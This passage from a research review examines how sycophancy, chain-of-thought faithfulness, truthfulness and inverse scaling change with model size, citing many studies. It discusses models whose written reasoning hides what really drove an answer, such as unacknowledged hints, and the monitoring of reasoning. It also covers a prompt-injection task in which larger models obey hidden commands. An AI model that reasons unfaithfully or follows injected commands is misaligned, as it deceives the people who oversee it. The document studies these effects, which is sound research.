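When the models were released is the weakest of the three explanations. The rise is not confined to models from 2022 and 2023, since it also appears in Qwen3 and Llama 3 when the user only objects. Newer post-training may still have reduced sycophancy on the original opinion questions, but none of the studies described here ran those questions on several sizes of a recent family. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) comes closest. It ran the opinion test on successive training stages of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, but on only one size of each,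 so it cannot show a size trend.

The measure and the family probably both matter, and the effect of each depends on the other. Llama 3's sycophancy rises with size more steeply than the other two families' on one version of the objection but clearly falls on the other, so no single number can describe how it changes with size.

### An experiment that would separate them

A researcher could take six open families with at least four sizes each and test the base and chat versions at every size. That makes at least 48 models, and Blank and colleagues evaluated 49. Each model would answer the 2022 opinion questions, factual questions with a wrong suggestion in the prompt, and factual questions followed by an objection that gives no reason. The factual questions should be ones that every model gets right without pressure. Each model should also have to identify which option the user favours, so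 that a model that misses the user's view is not counted as resisting it.

The slope of family f on test m can then be written as

s_fm = β_m + b_f + g_fm

where β_m is the average slope on that test, b_f is the family's general departure from the average, and g_fm is what remains for that family on that test. If the measure explains the reversal, β_m will be positive for the opinion questions and negative for the factual ones, with b_f and g_fm small. If the family explains it, b_f will be large, and a family that rises on one test will tend to rise on the others. A large g_fm would mean that researchers have to establish the trend separately for each combination of family and test. The base and chat versions need separate fits, because post-training can change the slope as well as the level.

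The effect of period is harder to isolate, because newer models differ from older ones in both pretraining and post-training. Researchers could give older and newer base models the same post-training at several sizes and compare their slopes. If the slopes match, the difference between periods comes from post-training. Blank and colleagues did something similar when they gave Tülu 3 the preference data from OLMo 3, but only at 7 and 8 billion parameters.

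Even this experiment would not fully explain the 2022 result, because Anthropic and Google never released the models that showed the original rise. Only those two companies could run the newer factual tests on them.

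## Faithfulness of written reasoning: a trend that was reproduced and then reinterpreted

Sycophancy rose with size in some families and not in others. A size trend in the faithfulness of written reasoning, found in one Anthropic family, did recur in models from other developers. But the researchers who reproduced it then found that part of the pattern came from how the test scored models that couldn't answer the questions.

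### Reasoning that a model writes down

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out steps before it answers. Suppose 30% of households own a television and 24% of those own at least four. A model asked what share of all households own at least four might write "24% of 30% is 7.2%" and then answer 7.2%. Writing out the steps often makes answers more accurate. Safety researchers also hope to spot bad intentions or flawed logic in the written steps.

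This only works if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Unfaithful reasoning can still be convincing. For example, a model might choose an answer because the user hinted at it, then write a technical argument that never mentions the hint.

Researchers cannot observe a model's real reasoning directly, so they look for signs that the written reasoning had no influence on the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four such tests on an Anthropic chat model with 175 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake, reworded it, or replaced it with dots. The dots did not improve accuracy and the rewording barely reduced it, so the model was probably not using the text just to gain computing time or to hide information in its phrasing. Cutting the reasoning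 short affected some tasks much more than others. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on school science questions.

If the reasoning never changes the answer, the answer was probably fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues call this post-hoc reasoning and treat it as a warning sign, although they note that it can still be faithful. For example, a doctor who recognises measles at a glance can truthfully explain afterwards that she identified it by the rash.

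### The V shape in Anthropic's models

To compare sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a cheaper measure, which I will call the same-answer rate in what follows.

The shortcut measure is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with its reasoning as without it, and a high rate counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. The justification for using it was that it predicted the results of the longer tests, such as which tasks scored as most faithful. But the longer tests had used the 175-billion-parameter model, so this is weak evidence that the shortcut works for small models.

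They applied it to a family of Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice tests. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight. On six, it changed its answer more often than every other model, and the same-answer rate plotted against model size forms a V with its lowest point at 13 billion parameters.

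Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smaller models were not capable enough to use reasoning, while the largest could often answer without it. They concluded that only models "of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task. This would be inverse scaling, in which results get worse as models get larger. Tests on addition problems supported their explanation, since the same-answer rate rose with model size and, at any given size, was higher for easier sums. They advised considering a smaller model when faithful explanations matter.

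All the models in the study were trained with RLHF, and Lanham and colleagues cautioned that results might differ for models trained in other ways. Base models might rely more on their own written steps, because they have only learned to continue text plausibly.

### The retest in three open families

Bentham and colleagues kept the measure and the eight tests and followed the original prompts where they could, but they tested different models. They used Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six Pythia DPO models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The third group consisted of FLAN-T5 models and FLAN-UL2, a separately pretrained model with 20 billion parameters.

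The trend partly recurred in the same direction in Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 70-billion-parameter one on six of the eight tests, close to Anthropic's seven. The two exceptions were the algebra problems and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. On both, reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy by more than nine points, far more than on any other test, and the model had to change some of its answers to gain that much.

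Pythia showed a V-shaped trend like the original. FLAN-T5 alone showed no particular trend, and the same-answer rate rose with size only when Bentham and colleagues included FLAN-UL2. FLAN-UL2 was pretrained differently, so that rise is weak evidence about the effect of size.

The turning point differed between model families. It was at 13 billion parameters in Anthropic's models, about 1 billion in Pythia, and below 7 billion in Llama 2. The Llama 2 estimate is imprecise because there were only three sizes, and the smallest already changed its answer more often than the 13-billion-parameter model on five of the eight tests. On addition problems, however, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model changed its answer most, so the turning point depended on the task even within one family.

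Pythia's V shape looks less like Anthropic's on closer inspection. Averaged over the eight tests, the same-answer rates from the smallest model to the largest were 98%, 82%, 88%, 24%, 29% and 30%. The 1-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate, which made it appear the most faithful, but no Pythia model did much better on these tests than guessing. Two independent random guesses among four options agree 25% of the time, so that model's 24% is about what random guessing would produce.

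The rise after 1 billion parameters also depends on the order of the options. When Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options and used the same new order with and without reasoning, the average rates for the three largest Pythia models were 36%, 32% and 29%. The rate kept falling as the models grew, so the curve was no longer V-shaped. In Llama 2, the comparison between 13 and 70 billion parameters came out the same way on all eight tests in either order.

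### A habit of choosing the same letter

The smallest Pythia model had a same-answer rate of 98% because it nearly always chose the same letter. For example, one of the tests was a version of TruthfulQA in which the correct option was always A, and the model scored 100% on it without reasoning. After the options were shuffled, its accuracy fell to 26%.

Such a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, but not because it worked out the answer in advance. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by asking each question twice without reasoning, the second time with the options shuffled, and counting how often the model kept the same letter. They then divided one rate by the other:

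normalised score = same-answer rate / same-letter rate after shuffling

Suppose a small model nearly always picks A. On 95% of questions it gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and on 95% it keeps the same letter after the options are shuffled, so its normalised score is 0.95/0.95 = 1. An accurate large model might give the same answer with and without reasoning on 90% of questions but keep the same letter on only 30%, because it follows the correct option to its new position. Its score is 0.90/0.30 = 3. The small model therefore looks slightly less faithful than the large one on the original measure, but the large model looks three times worse after normalisation.

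These figures are invented but consistent with the published results. A model that always follows the content of an option keeps the same letter about a quarter of the time when four options are reordered, so 30% is realistic for an accurate model. Bentham and colleagues also ran a related check, putting the options in one order for the prompt with reasoning and another for the prompt without it. The table shows the results on ARC-Easy, a test of school science.

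| Model | Same answer, options in the same order | Same answer, options in different orders | Accuracy with reasoning, options in different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 100.0% | 25.0% | 26.4% |
| Pythia DPO 1B | 39.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 34.2% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.9% | 67.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

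Changing the order removed the smallest Pythia model's consistency but hardly affected the largest Llama 2 model. Pythia's V shape also disappeared on this test, leaving all three models at about 25%.

### Why the corrected score follows accuracy

The last two columns of the table are almost the same. Once the letter habit is gone, the same-answer rate is close to the model's accuracy. The normalised score has the same problem of following accuracy. Across models and tests, a linear regression on accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the normalised score, compared with 2.5% of the variation in the original measure.

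A simple model shows why. Suppose a language model knows the answer to a share k of four-option questions and gets those right with or without reasoning. On the rest it guesses at random each time. Then:

- Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4.
- Its same-answer rate is also k + (1 − k)/4, because two random guesses agree a quarter of the time.
- Its same-letter rate after shuffling is 1/4, because a known answer lands on the same letter a quarter of the time, and so does a guess.

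The normalised score is therefore four times the accuracy, and it rises from 1 for a model that knows none of the answers to 4 for a model that knows them all. If the model chooses A whenever it doesn't know the answer, the score becomes 1/(1 − 3k/4), which also rises from 1 to 4. In both cases the score depends only on how many answers the model knows, not on whether its written reasoning accurately describes how it reached them.

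The original measure did not follow accuracy because weak models can have very different same-answer rates. A model that always picks A scores 100%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. Accurate models also score high, but because they know the answers. The V shape can therefore arise in any family whose smallest models favour one letter, middle models answer more erratically, and largest models know the answers.

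Bentham and colleagues could not check whether this explains Anthropic's V shape, and Anthropic's small models may not have had the letter habit. The habit also doesn't fully explain the right-hand side of the V, because Llama 2's same-answer rate still rose with size after normalisation.

The remaining dispute is about what that rise means. Lanham and colleagues expected it, since a model that already knows the answer has little use for its reasoning. This is a concern for anyone who monitors reasoning to predict what a model will do, because text that has no influence on the answer may be a poor guide to it. Bentham and colleagues object to inferring that a model's reasoning is less faithful because the model is more accurate. If that inference were right, a highly capable model with plausible explanations would have to reason differently from people on every task it solves well. Their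 objection seems right if faithfulness means accurate description, since the same-answer rate measures only whether the model needed its reasoning.

### Tasks that a model can't do in its head

If the trend depends on whether a model needs its reasoning, it should change with the task. Two studies from 2026 support this.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer from part of its reasoning. They compared DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) with four smaller Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) trained to imitate it. At the start of the reasoning on MMLU questions, the probes generally predicted the answer more accurately for larger models, although they performed similarly for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Lanham and colleagues had found a trend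 in the same direction with a different measure and older models.

The results also depended on the task. In DeepSeek-R1, the probes often identified the answer to an MMLU question long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and the text became more informative at nearly the same rate. Boppana and colleagues left this harder test out of the size comparison because the smaller models tended to pick the same answer choice repeatedly, the same kind of bias that had distorted the Pythia results.

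Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, designed a task that models could hardly do without written steps. Four letters start in four boxes, and the model tracks them through up to 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue. A model that relies on the text carries the error through the remaining swaps to the final answer.

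Reliance rose with size in all three families that Xin tested at several sizes. Chat versions of Qwen3 followed the altered step 18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and almost 100% at 14 billion. The rate rose from 27% at 1 billion to 98% at 12 billion for Gemma 3, and from 7% at 1 billion to 73% at 8 billion for Llama 3.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Without written steps, even the capable models averaged only 4.1% accuracy on problems with four or more swaps, about the same as guessing (4.2%). With written steps, the largest Qwen3 chat model solved nearly every problem. It would look very faithful by Lanham and colleagues' measure, because its answer would change almost every time the steps were removed. Larger models can therefore seem less faithful on questions they can answer without written steps and more faithful on problems they have to work through.

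Accuracy also confounds this measure. Across all 25 models, including early training versions of OLMo 2, reliance correlated at 0.99 with how accurately a model tracked the boxes before the altered step. Xin therefore also looked only at problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to that point. Reliance still rose with size among the twelve most capable models, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This control only partly removes the effect of accuracy, because a model must also handle the later swaps correctly to count as following the error. When capable models failed to follow it, they mostly made some other mistake and rarely returned to the correct answer, which looks more like poor tracking than like ignoring the text.

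Xin's results are also relevant to Lanham and colleagues' caution about RLHF. At 4 billion parameters and above, the base and chat versions of Qwen3 differed in reliance by less than 3 percentage points when their earlier steps were correct. The only large gap was 28 points at 1.7 billion parameters, where the chat version was also much better at the task. For this family and task, post-training made little difference to reliance beyond its effect on ability. The results don't settle whether the same is true of Anthropic's models, or of ordinary exam questions, where a model may or may not use its reasoning to answer.

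Parameter count was a poor way to compare families. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters relied on its steps less than the Qwen3 chat model with 1.7 billion (73% against 85%) and was less accurate at tracking the boxes. In a new family, accuracy on the task would predict reliance better than size.

### Whether an explanation mentions what mattered

Other researchers ask whether an explanation names the things that influenced the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues call this property explanatory faithfulness in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025). They distinguish it from causal faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning and is the kind Lanham and colleagues studied. An explanation written after the answer can be faithful only in the explanatory sense.

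Siegel and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word. In one example, a text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the model had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It first answered that it couldn't tell from the text. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe the building, the model answered that he was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention the word. A faithful model's explanations should mention inserted words more often when those words change the answer than when they don't.

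Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. Larger models were more faithful within each family, the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues had found for causal faithfulness. With so many families, this is strong evidence that faithfulness generally rises with size. But every measure of faithfulness also rose with accuracy on the underlying questions. Siegel and colleagues add that these were ordinary common-sense tasks, which give a capable model little incentive to hide anything. The trend may not hold when people would disapprove of a model's real reasons.

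Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, also found a rise with model size. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit a text just enough to change their own classification of it, such as turning a positive film review into a negative one. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. The test requires editing skill as well as self-knowledge, so a small model may fail because it edits badly.

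The rise does not seem to continue indefinitely. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Five other language models then predict its decision about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the improvement in their accuracy divided by the largest possible improvement. For Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, explanations raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, giving a score of 10.3/28.8, or about 36%.

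Within Qwen 3, the score rose at every step, from 11% at 0.6 billion parameters to 36% at 32 billion. In Gemma 3, it rose from 18% at 1 billion to 37% at 4 billion, then was about 34% or 35% in the two larger models. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. The three GPT-5 models scored between 33% and 35%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34%, above both the smaller Haiku at 27% and the larger Opus at 28%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size stops mattering much beyond a modest level of capability, a pattern that testing only Qwen 3 would not have revealed.

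Even the trend in Qwen 3 depended on whether the predicting models could see the original answer, as they could in the main test. When Mayne and colleagues hid it, explanations improved predictions of the smallest Qwen 3 model the most. Repetition by a small model had again changed the apparent effect of size, because this model almost always gave the same classification and a single response therefore revealed a lot about how it would behave.

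A study of hints found little relation between model size and faithfulness, though that result is also sensitive to the method of measurement. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models questions with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Models did so in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, and size explained only 7% of the variation (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and OLMo 3.1, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

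Young measured size by active parameters, the ones a model uses for each piece of text. Several of the models have many more parameters in total. For the eleven models with published sizes, replacing active with total parameters raises R² from 0.07 to about 0.55. The study therefore can't rule out a relation between size and acknowledgment. The higher R² doesn't show that size causes acknowledgment, though, since the eleven models come from eight developers with different training recipes.

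The best comparison within one family is between two OLMo models. According to the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, acknowledgment of hints rose from 56.9% at 7 billion parameters to 81.0% at 32 billion. According to Young's other classifier, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three models, it fell from 80.2% to 71.9% on the same responses. Rates for a single model also differed between studies, with DeepSeek-R1 acknowledging hints 74.8% of the time in this study and 39% in an earlier one. Young attributes the difference partly to this study's more explicit hints and its different way of judging responses.

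### What a successful replication can establish

Bentham and colleagues applied the same measure to different models. This kind of retest can show whether a score behaves similarly in other model families, but not whether it measures faithfulness. If small models in many families favour one answer letter, a measure that counts this preference as unfaithfulness will give a similar false result in all of them, and the trend will replicate.

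Testing more families doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Accuracy rises with size in almost every family, so any measure that depends on accuracy tends to produce a consistent trend. The slopes may then vary little between families, and predictions for a new family may be good, even though the researchers have misunderstood what they are predicting. The agreement across Siegel and colleagues' 13 families has the same weakness, although their measure at least compares words that changed the answer with words that did not.

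One easy safeguard is to score artificial models whose behaviour is known in advance. Testing three programs that do no reasoning would have exposed both problems with the same-answer rate. A program that always picks A would score 100%, one that guesses at random would score about 25%, and one that looks up the correct answers would score 100%.

Comparing models only on questions they all answer correctly, a useful control in sycophancy tests, would not work here. If a model is right both with and without its reasoning, its same-answer rate is 100% by definition. Researchers need to try a different intervention, such as Xin's altered steps, both on tasks that models can do without reasoning and on tasks they can't.

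The retest still supports the prediction that, on questions a chat model can mostly answer already, a larger version from the same developer will probably change its answer less often after writing out its reasoning. The evidence isn't enough to predict the model size at which this begins, or to conclude that the larger model's reasoning is a less accurate account of how it reached the answer.

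## Truthfulness and inverse scaling: trends that changed in larger or post-trained models

Researchers first reported the faithfulness trend in a single model family, but they tested truthfulness in four families from the start. In 2021, the largest model in each family gave more false answers than the smallest, another case of inverse scaling. Within two years, the trend had reversed in newer base models and in some post-trained ones.

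### Larger models repeated more misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* from 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tested their first questions on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

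An answer counts as truthful if it makes no false claim, so "No comment" is truthful but uninformative. Lin and colleagues graded full-sentence answers from GPT-3, GPT-2, GPT-Neo/J (an open variant of GPT-3 with different training text) and UnifiedQA, which has a different architecture and was further trained to answer questions.

| Family | Sizes, smallest to largest | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
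|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350M to 175B | 37.0% to 20.4% | 14.2% to 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125M to 6B | 43.6% to 26.8% | 10.3% to 18.2% |
| GPT-2 | 117M to 1.5B | 35.4% to 29.3% | 12.4% to 20.8% |
| UnifiedQA | 60M to 2.8B | 58.0% to 54.0% | 8.0% to 19.1% |

A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest GPT-3 to 58%, the best result for any model. A human participant scored 94%.

The last column rises in every family because small models often avoided falsehoods by giving uninformative answers. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The share of GPT-3's answers that were true but uninformative fell from about 23% in the smallest model to 2% in the largest, which more than accounts for the drop in truthfulness. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which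 doesn't allow uninformative answers. The largest GPT-Neo/J scored 12% below the smallest, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

Lin and colleagues attribute the trend to pretraining, which rewards models for predicting text accurately. People often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a model that predicts text better should repeat the claim more often. They call this an imitative falsehood. Other mistakes, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 times 123, should become rarer as larger models predict text better.

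The paper's checks support this explanation. In every family, larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions made by changing one to three words in the originals. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference.

The filtering distorted the trend slightly, since it removed questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, regardless of how smaller models did. On the 380 unfiltered questions, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.378 at 350 million parameters to 0.258 at 6.7 billion, then rose to 0.284 at 175 billion. The decline up to 6.7 billion parameters was real, but its continuation to 175 billion may have come from the filtering.

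### Newer base models broke the pattern

The four families seemed consistent enough to predict the trend in a fifth. From the smallest model to the largest, truthfulness fell by about 6 points per tenfold increase in parameters in GPT-3, 10 in GPT-Neo/J, 6 in GPT-2 and 2 in UnifiedQA. The average fall is 6 points, with a standard deviation of about 3. For a fifth family from the same population, the prediction error would be about 3.5 points, and the chance that truthfulness rises with size would be less than one in ten.

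Meta's LLaMA base models did not fit this prediction. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that 33% of answers were truthful at 7 billion parameters and 47% at 13 billion. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) lists 57% for the 65-billion-parameter version. Truthfulness therefore rose by about 25 points per tenfold increase in size, which differs from the earlier average by almost nine times the prediction error.

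Automatic graders scored these answers, but grading is unlikely to explain such a large difference, because the largest GPT-3 scored 28% in the same comparison, not far from its original 20.4%. The larger LLaMA models also did not simply avoid answering. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reports that the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose with model size, from 29% for the smallest LLaMA model to 41%, 48% and 53% for the larger ones.

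LLaMA had no post-training, so a change in pretraining must have been enough to reverse the trend. Lin and colleagues later added results for Gopher, a base model whose training text DeepMind had filtered more heavily for high-quality sources. Multiple-choice scores also rose with size among the largest Gopher models.

The prediction failed because the four families were too similar to show how much model families can differ. Three were GPT models or a close variant, and Lin and colleagues expected GPT-3's imitative falsehoods to recur in GPT-Neo/J because the training text was similar. Testing another similar family would only have increased confidence in the wrong prediction.

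### Post-training could reverse the trend or lower the score

Anthropic's early models provide a cleaner comparison because researchers tested the same family with and without post-training. The base models showed inverse scaling on the multiple-choice questions, as GPT-3 had. After the training stage that mimics a helpful-assistant prompt, scores rose with size among the largest models. The question format differed slightly between the two versions, but it probably didn't cause the reversal, because *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports trying both formats on the base models and keeping the one that worked slightly better.

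In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues found that RLHF made Anthropic's large models more truthful, and that the gain grew with model size. On many ability tests, RLHF lowered small models' scores but raised those of large models. They warned in a footnote that alignment research on small models could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

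InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, showed a similar difference between sizes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, except for a 1.3-billion-parameter version that was still being trained to predict text during RLHF. That version did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

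The type of post-training also mattered. Three chat models built on LLaMA had very different scores:

| Base model | Truthful before post-training | Chat model | Truthful after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 47% | Vicuna | 84% |
| LLaMA 65B | 57% | Alpaca | 47% |
| LLaMA 65B | 57% | Dromedary | 72% |

Vicuna's post-training raised truthfulness by 37 points, while moving from the 13-billion-parameter to the 65-billion-parameter base model added only 10. Alpaca's post-training cancelled that gain.

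RLHF does not always improve truthfulness either. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions fell by an average of 25% after RLHF, and that most of the loss came from the instruction tuning before the preference training. Bai and colleagues had found a gain on the same kind of question. As with sycophancy, knowing that a developer used RLHF is not enough to predict its effect.

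### What TruthfulQA measures now

The early scores are now mainly of historical interest. Lin and colleagues calculated that if InstructGPT's slow improvement continued in a straight line, a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version. They expected faster progress, which has since happened. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach the human score on a revised version with two options per question. That leaves little room for a size trend among the best models.

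High scores on the multiple-choice versions may partly reflect clues in the options. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the question. In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* introduced the two-option version. It reports that models scored very similarly on both versions, which suggests that they had not relied much on those clues.

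In the new version, the wording of the answers also gives clues to which ones are true. Namjoo and colleagues identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, using six features of the wording, such as length and the number of negations. Negation was the most useful feature. This is partly legitimate, since the right response to a misconception is often "no", but a model could use the same clue without knowing the facts. They also cite a 4-billion-parameter model that reached 83% after training on the answer options alone.

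If larger models are better at using such clues, their scores could rise with size even if their truthfulness did not. This can't explain LLaMA's rise, because those models wrote their own answers. Tests with free-form answers have other problems, though. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. A high score also doesn't guarantee factual knowledge. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was truthful on 70% of TruthfulQA questions but correctly answered only 4% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

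### A contest for tasks that get worse with size

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted a dataset with results from GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organisers also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task could not win just by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes, all third prizes.

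Most of the models were base models: GPT-2, GPT-3, Meta's OPT, Anthropic's series, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. McKenzie and colleagues also tested post-trained series from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most winning tasks showed inverse scaling in most of the series.

In Memo Trap, one of the winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a model must finish a familiar saying with an unfamiliar word. When told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", larger models were more likely than smaller ones to choose "fonder". The trend was very similar in every model series. On Repetitive Algebra, another winning task, GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models got worse with size, while OPT mostly recovered or improved.

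Post-training sometimes made inverse scaling worse. In Resisting Correction, a model has to copy a sentence without fixing its mistakes. Accuracy fell more steeply with size in Anthropic's RLHF models and OpenAI's fine-tuned models, even though their developers had trained them to follow instructions.

The contest can't show how common inverse scaling is, because entrants were searching for it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives a better idea for newer families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Inverse scaling appeared on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On those problems, small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%, but the gap is partly due to selecting problems on which large models did worse.

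### PaLM and the U-shaped curve

The prize also favoured tasks on which scores were still falling at the largest model sizes available, and some of those scores might have been about to recover. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. Accuracy improved steadily on one task and followed a U-shaped curve on the other six, falling and then rising.

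| U-shaped task | What the model has to do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, ignoring the outcome | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid deduction | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence, mistakes included | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
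| Memo Trap | End a famous saying differently | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Negation QA | Answer a question containing "not" | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |

On four of these six U-shaped tasks, the 540-billion-parameter model still scored below the 1-billion-parameter one.

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task. In Hindsight Neglect, the true task is to work out whether a bet was worth taking, and the distractor is to check whether it won. In the prompt's examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so both tasks give the same answers. They give different answers on the final question, which might describe a bad bet that won. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the distractor task and answers wrongly, and a large model does the true task.

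A simple formula shows how this produces a U. Suppose a model does the true task on a share t of two-option questions, does the distractor on a share d, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

t + (1 − t − d)/2 = 1/2 + (t − d)/2

Accuracy falls while the share of questions on which models do the distractor task grows faster than the share on which they do the true task, and it recovers once the true-task share grows faster. If models guess between two answers on the remaining questions, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's 20% accuracy on Hindsight Neglect would mean that its distractor share exceeded its true-task share by 60 percentage points. The 1-billion and 62-billion models had nearly equal scores, but the smaller one may have been guessing while the larger one did the true task on some questions and the distractor task on others.

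Wei, Kim and colleagues call this account speculative and did not test it directly. It fits their finding that adding one solved example to the prompt made all four remaining inverse trends U-shaped or flat, since an example helps to show which task the user wants. Written reasoning also raised the largest model's accuracy on Negation QA to 89.0%. The account fits Modus Tollens less well, because the smallest model scored 100%, not the chance-level accuracy expected from guessing. The correct answer there is always "Yes", so a small model that favours that word gets everything right.

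The account leaves open whether every inverse trend will eventually reverse. McKenzie and colleagues think a recovery is plausible for distractor tasks but harder to predict when the cause is imitation of undesirable text. They place TruthfulQA in this second category. A larger model might learn when not to repeat a misconception, or it might repeat it more reliably.

### Larger models and differently trained models

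Wei, Kim and colleagues conclude that an inverse trend may not continue past the largest size tested. But size does not fully explain PaLM's recovery. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM had fewer parameters than the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models and used about half as much training compute. It scored 57.7% on Modus Tollens, while those models scored near 0%. At least part of the difference must come from something else about how Google trained PaLM.

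Predicting a larger model's performance from smaller ones can fail even under the same training recipe, and trends can reverse in either direction. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, a model has to repeat or capitalise text without obeying commands hidden in it. Models improved up to about 10²¹ training operations, then got worse as they became better at following the hidden commands.

Using base models to predict how a chat model will behave assumes that post-training doesn't change the trend with size. To check this, a developer needs to compare models before and after post-training at several sizes. Testing more base models can't check it, however large they are. Anthropic tested truthfulness in base and post-trained models of the same sizes, and only the post-trained ones improved with size at the top of the range.

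Comparing successive commercial models does not test the two predictions separately. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% in GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether that GPT-4 had been through RLHF, or whether it belonged in the same series as its predecessors. On Modus Tollens, they had results for GPT-4 with and without RLHF. Both versions were nearly perfect, so RLHF was not necessary for the recovery on that task. On Memo Trap, both versions still scored below chance.

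## Evaluation awareness: a law across four families that failed when more sizes were tested

The early truthfulness results misled people because the tested families were too alike. A 2025 study of evaluation awareness tested four families from four developers and concluded that a single law described them all. But half of its models came from one family, and the researchers had left out a fifth family that didn't fit. When another researcher tested that fifth family and two others, evaluation awareness didn't rise steadily with size in any of the three.

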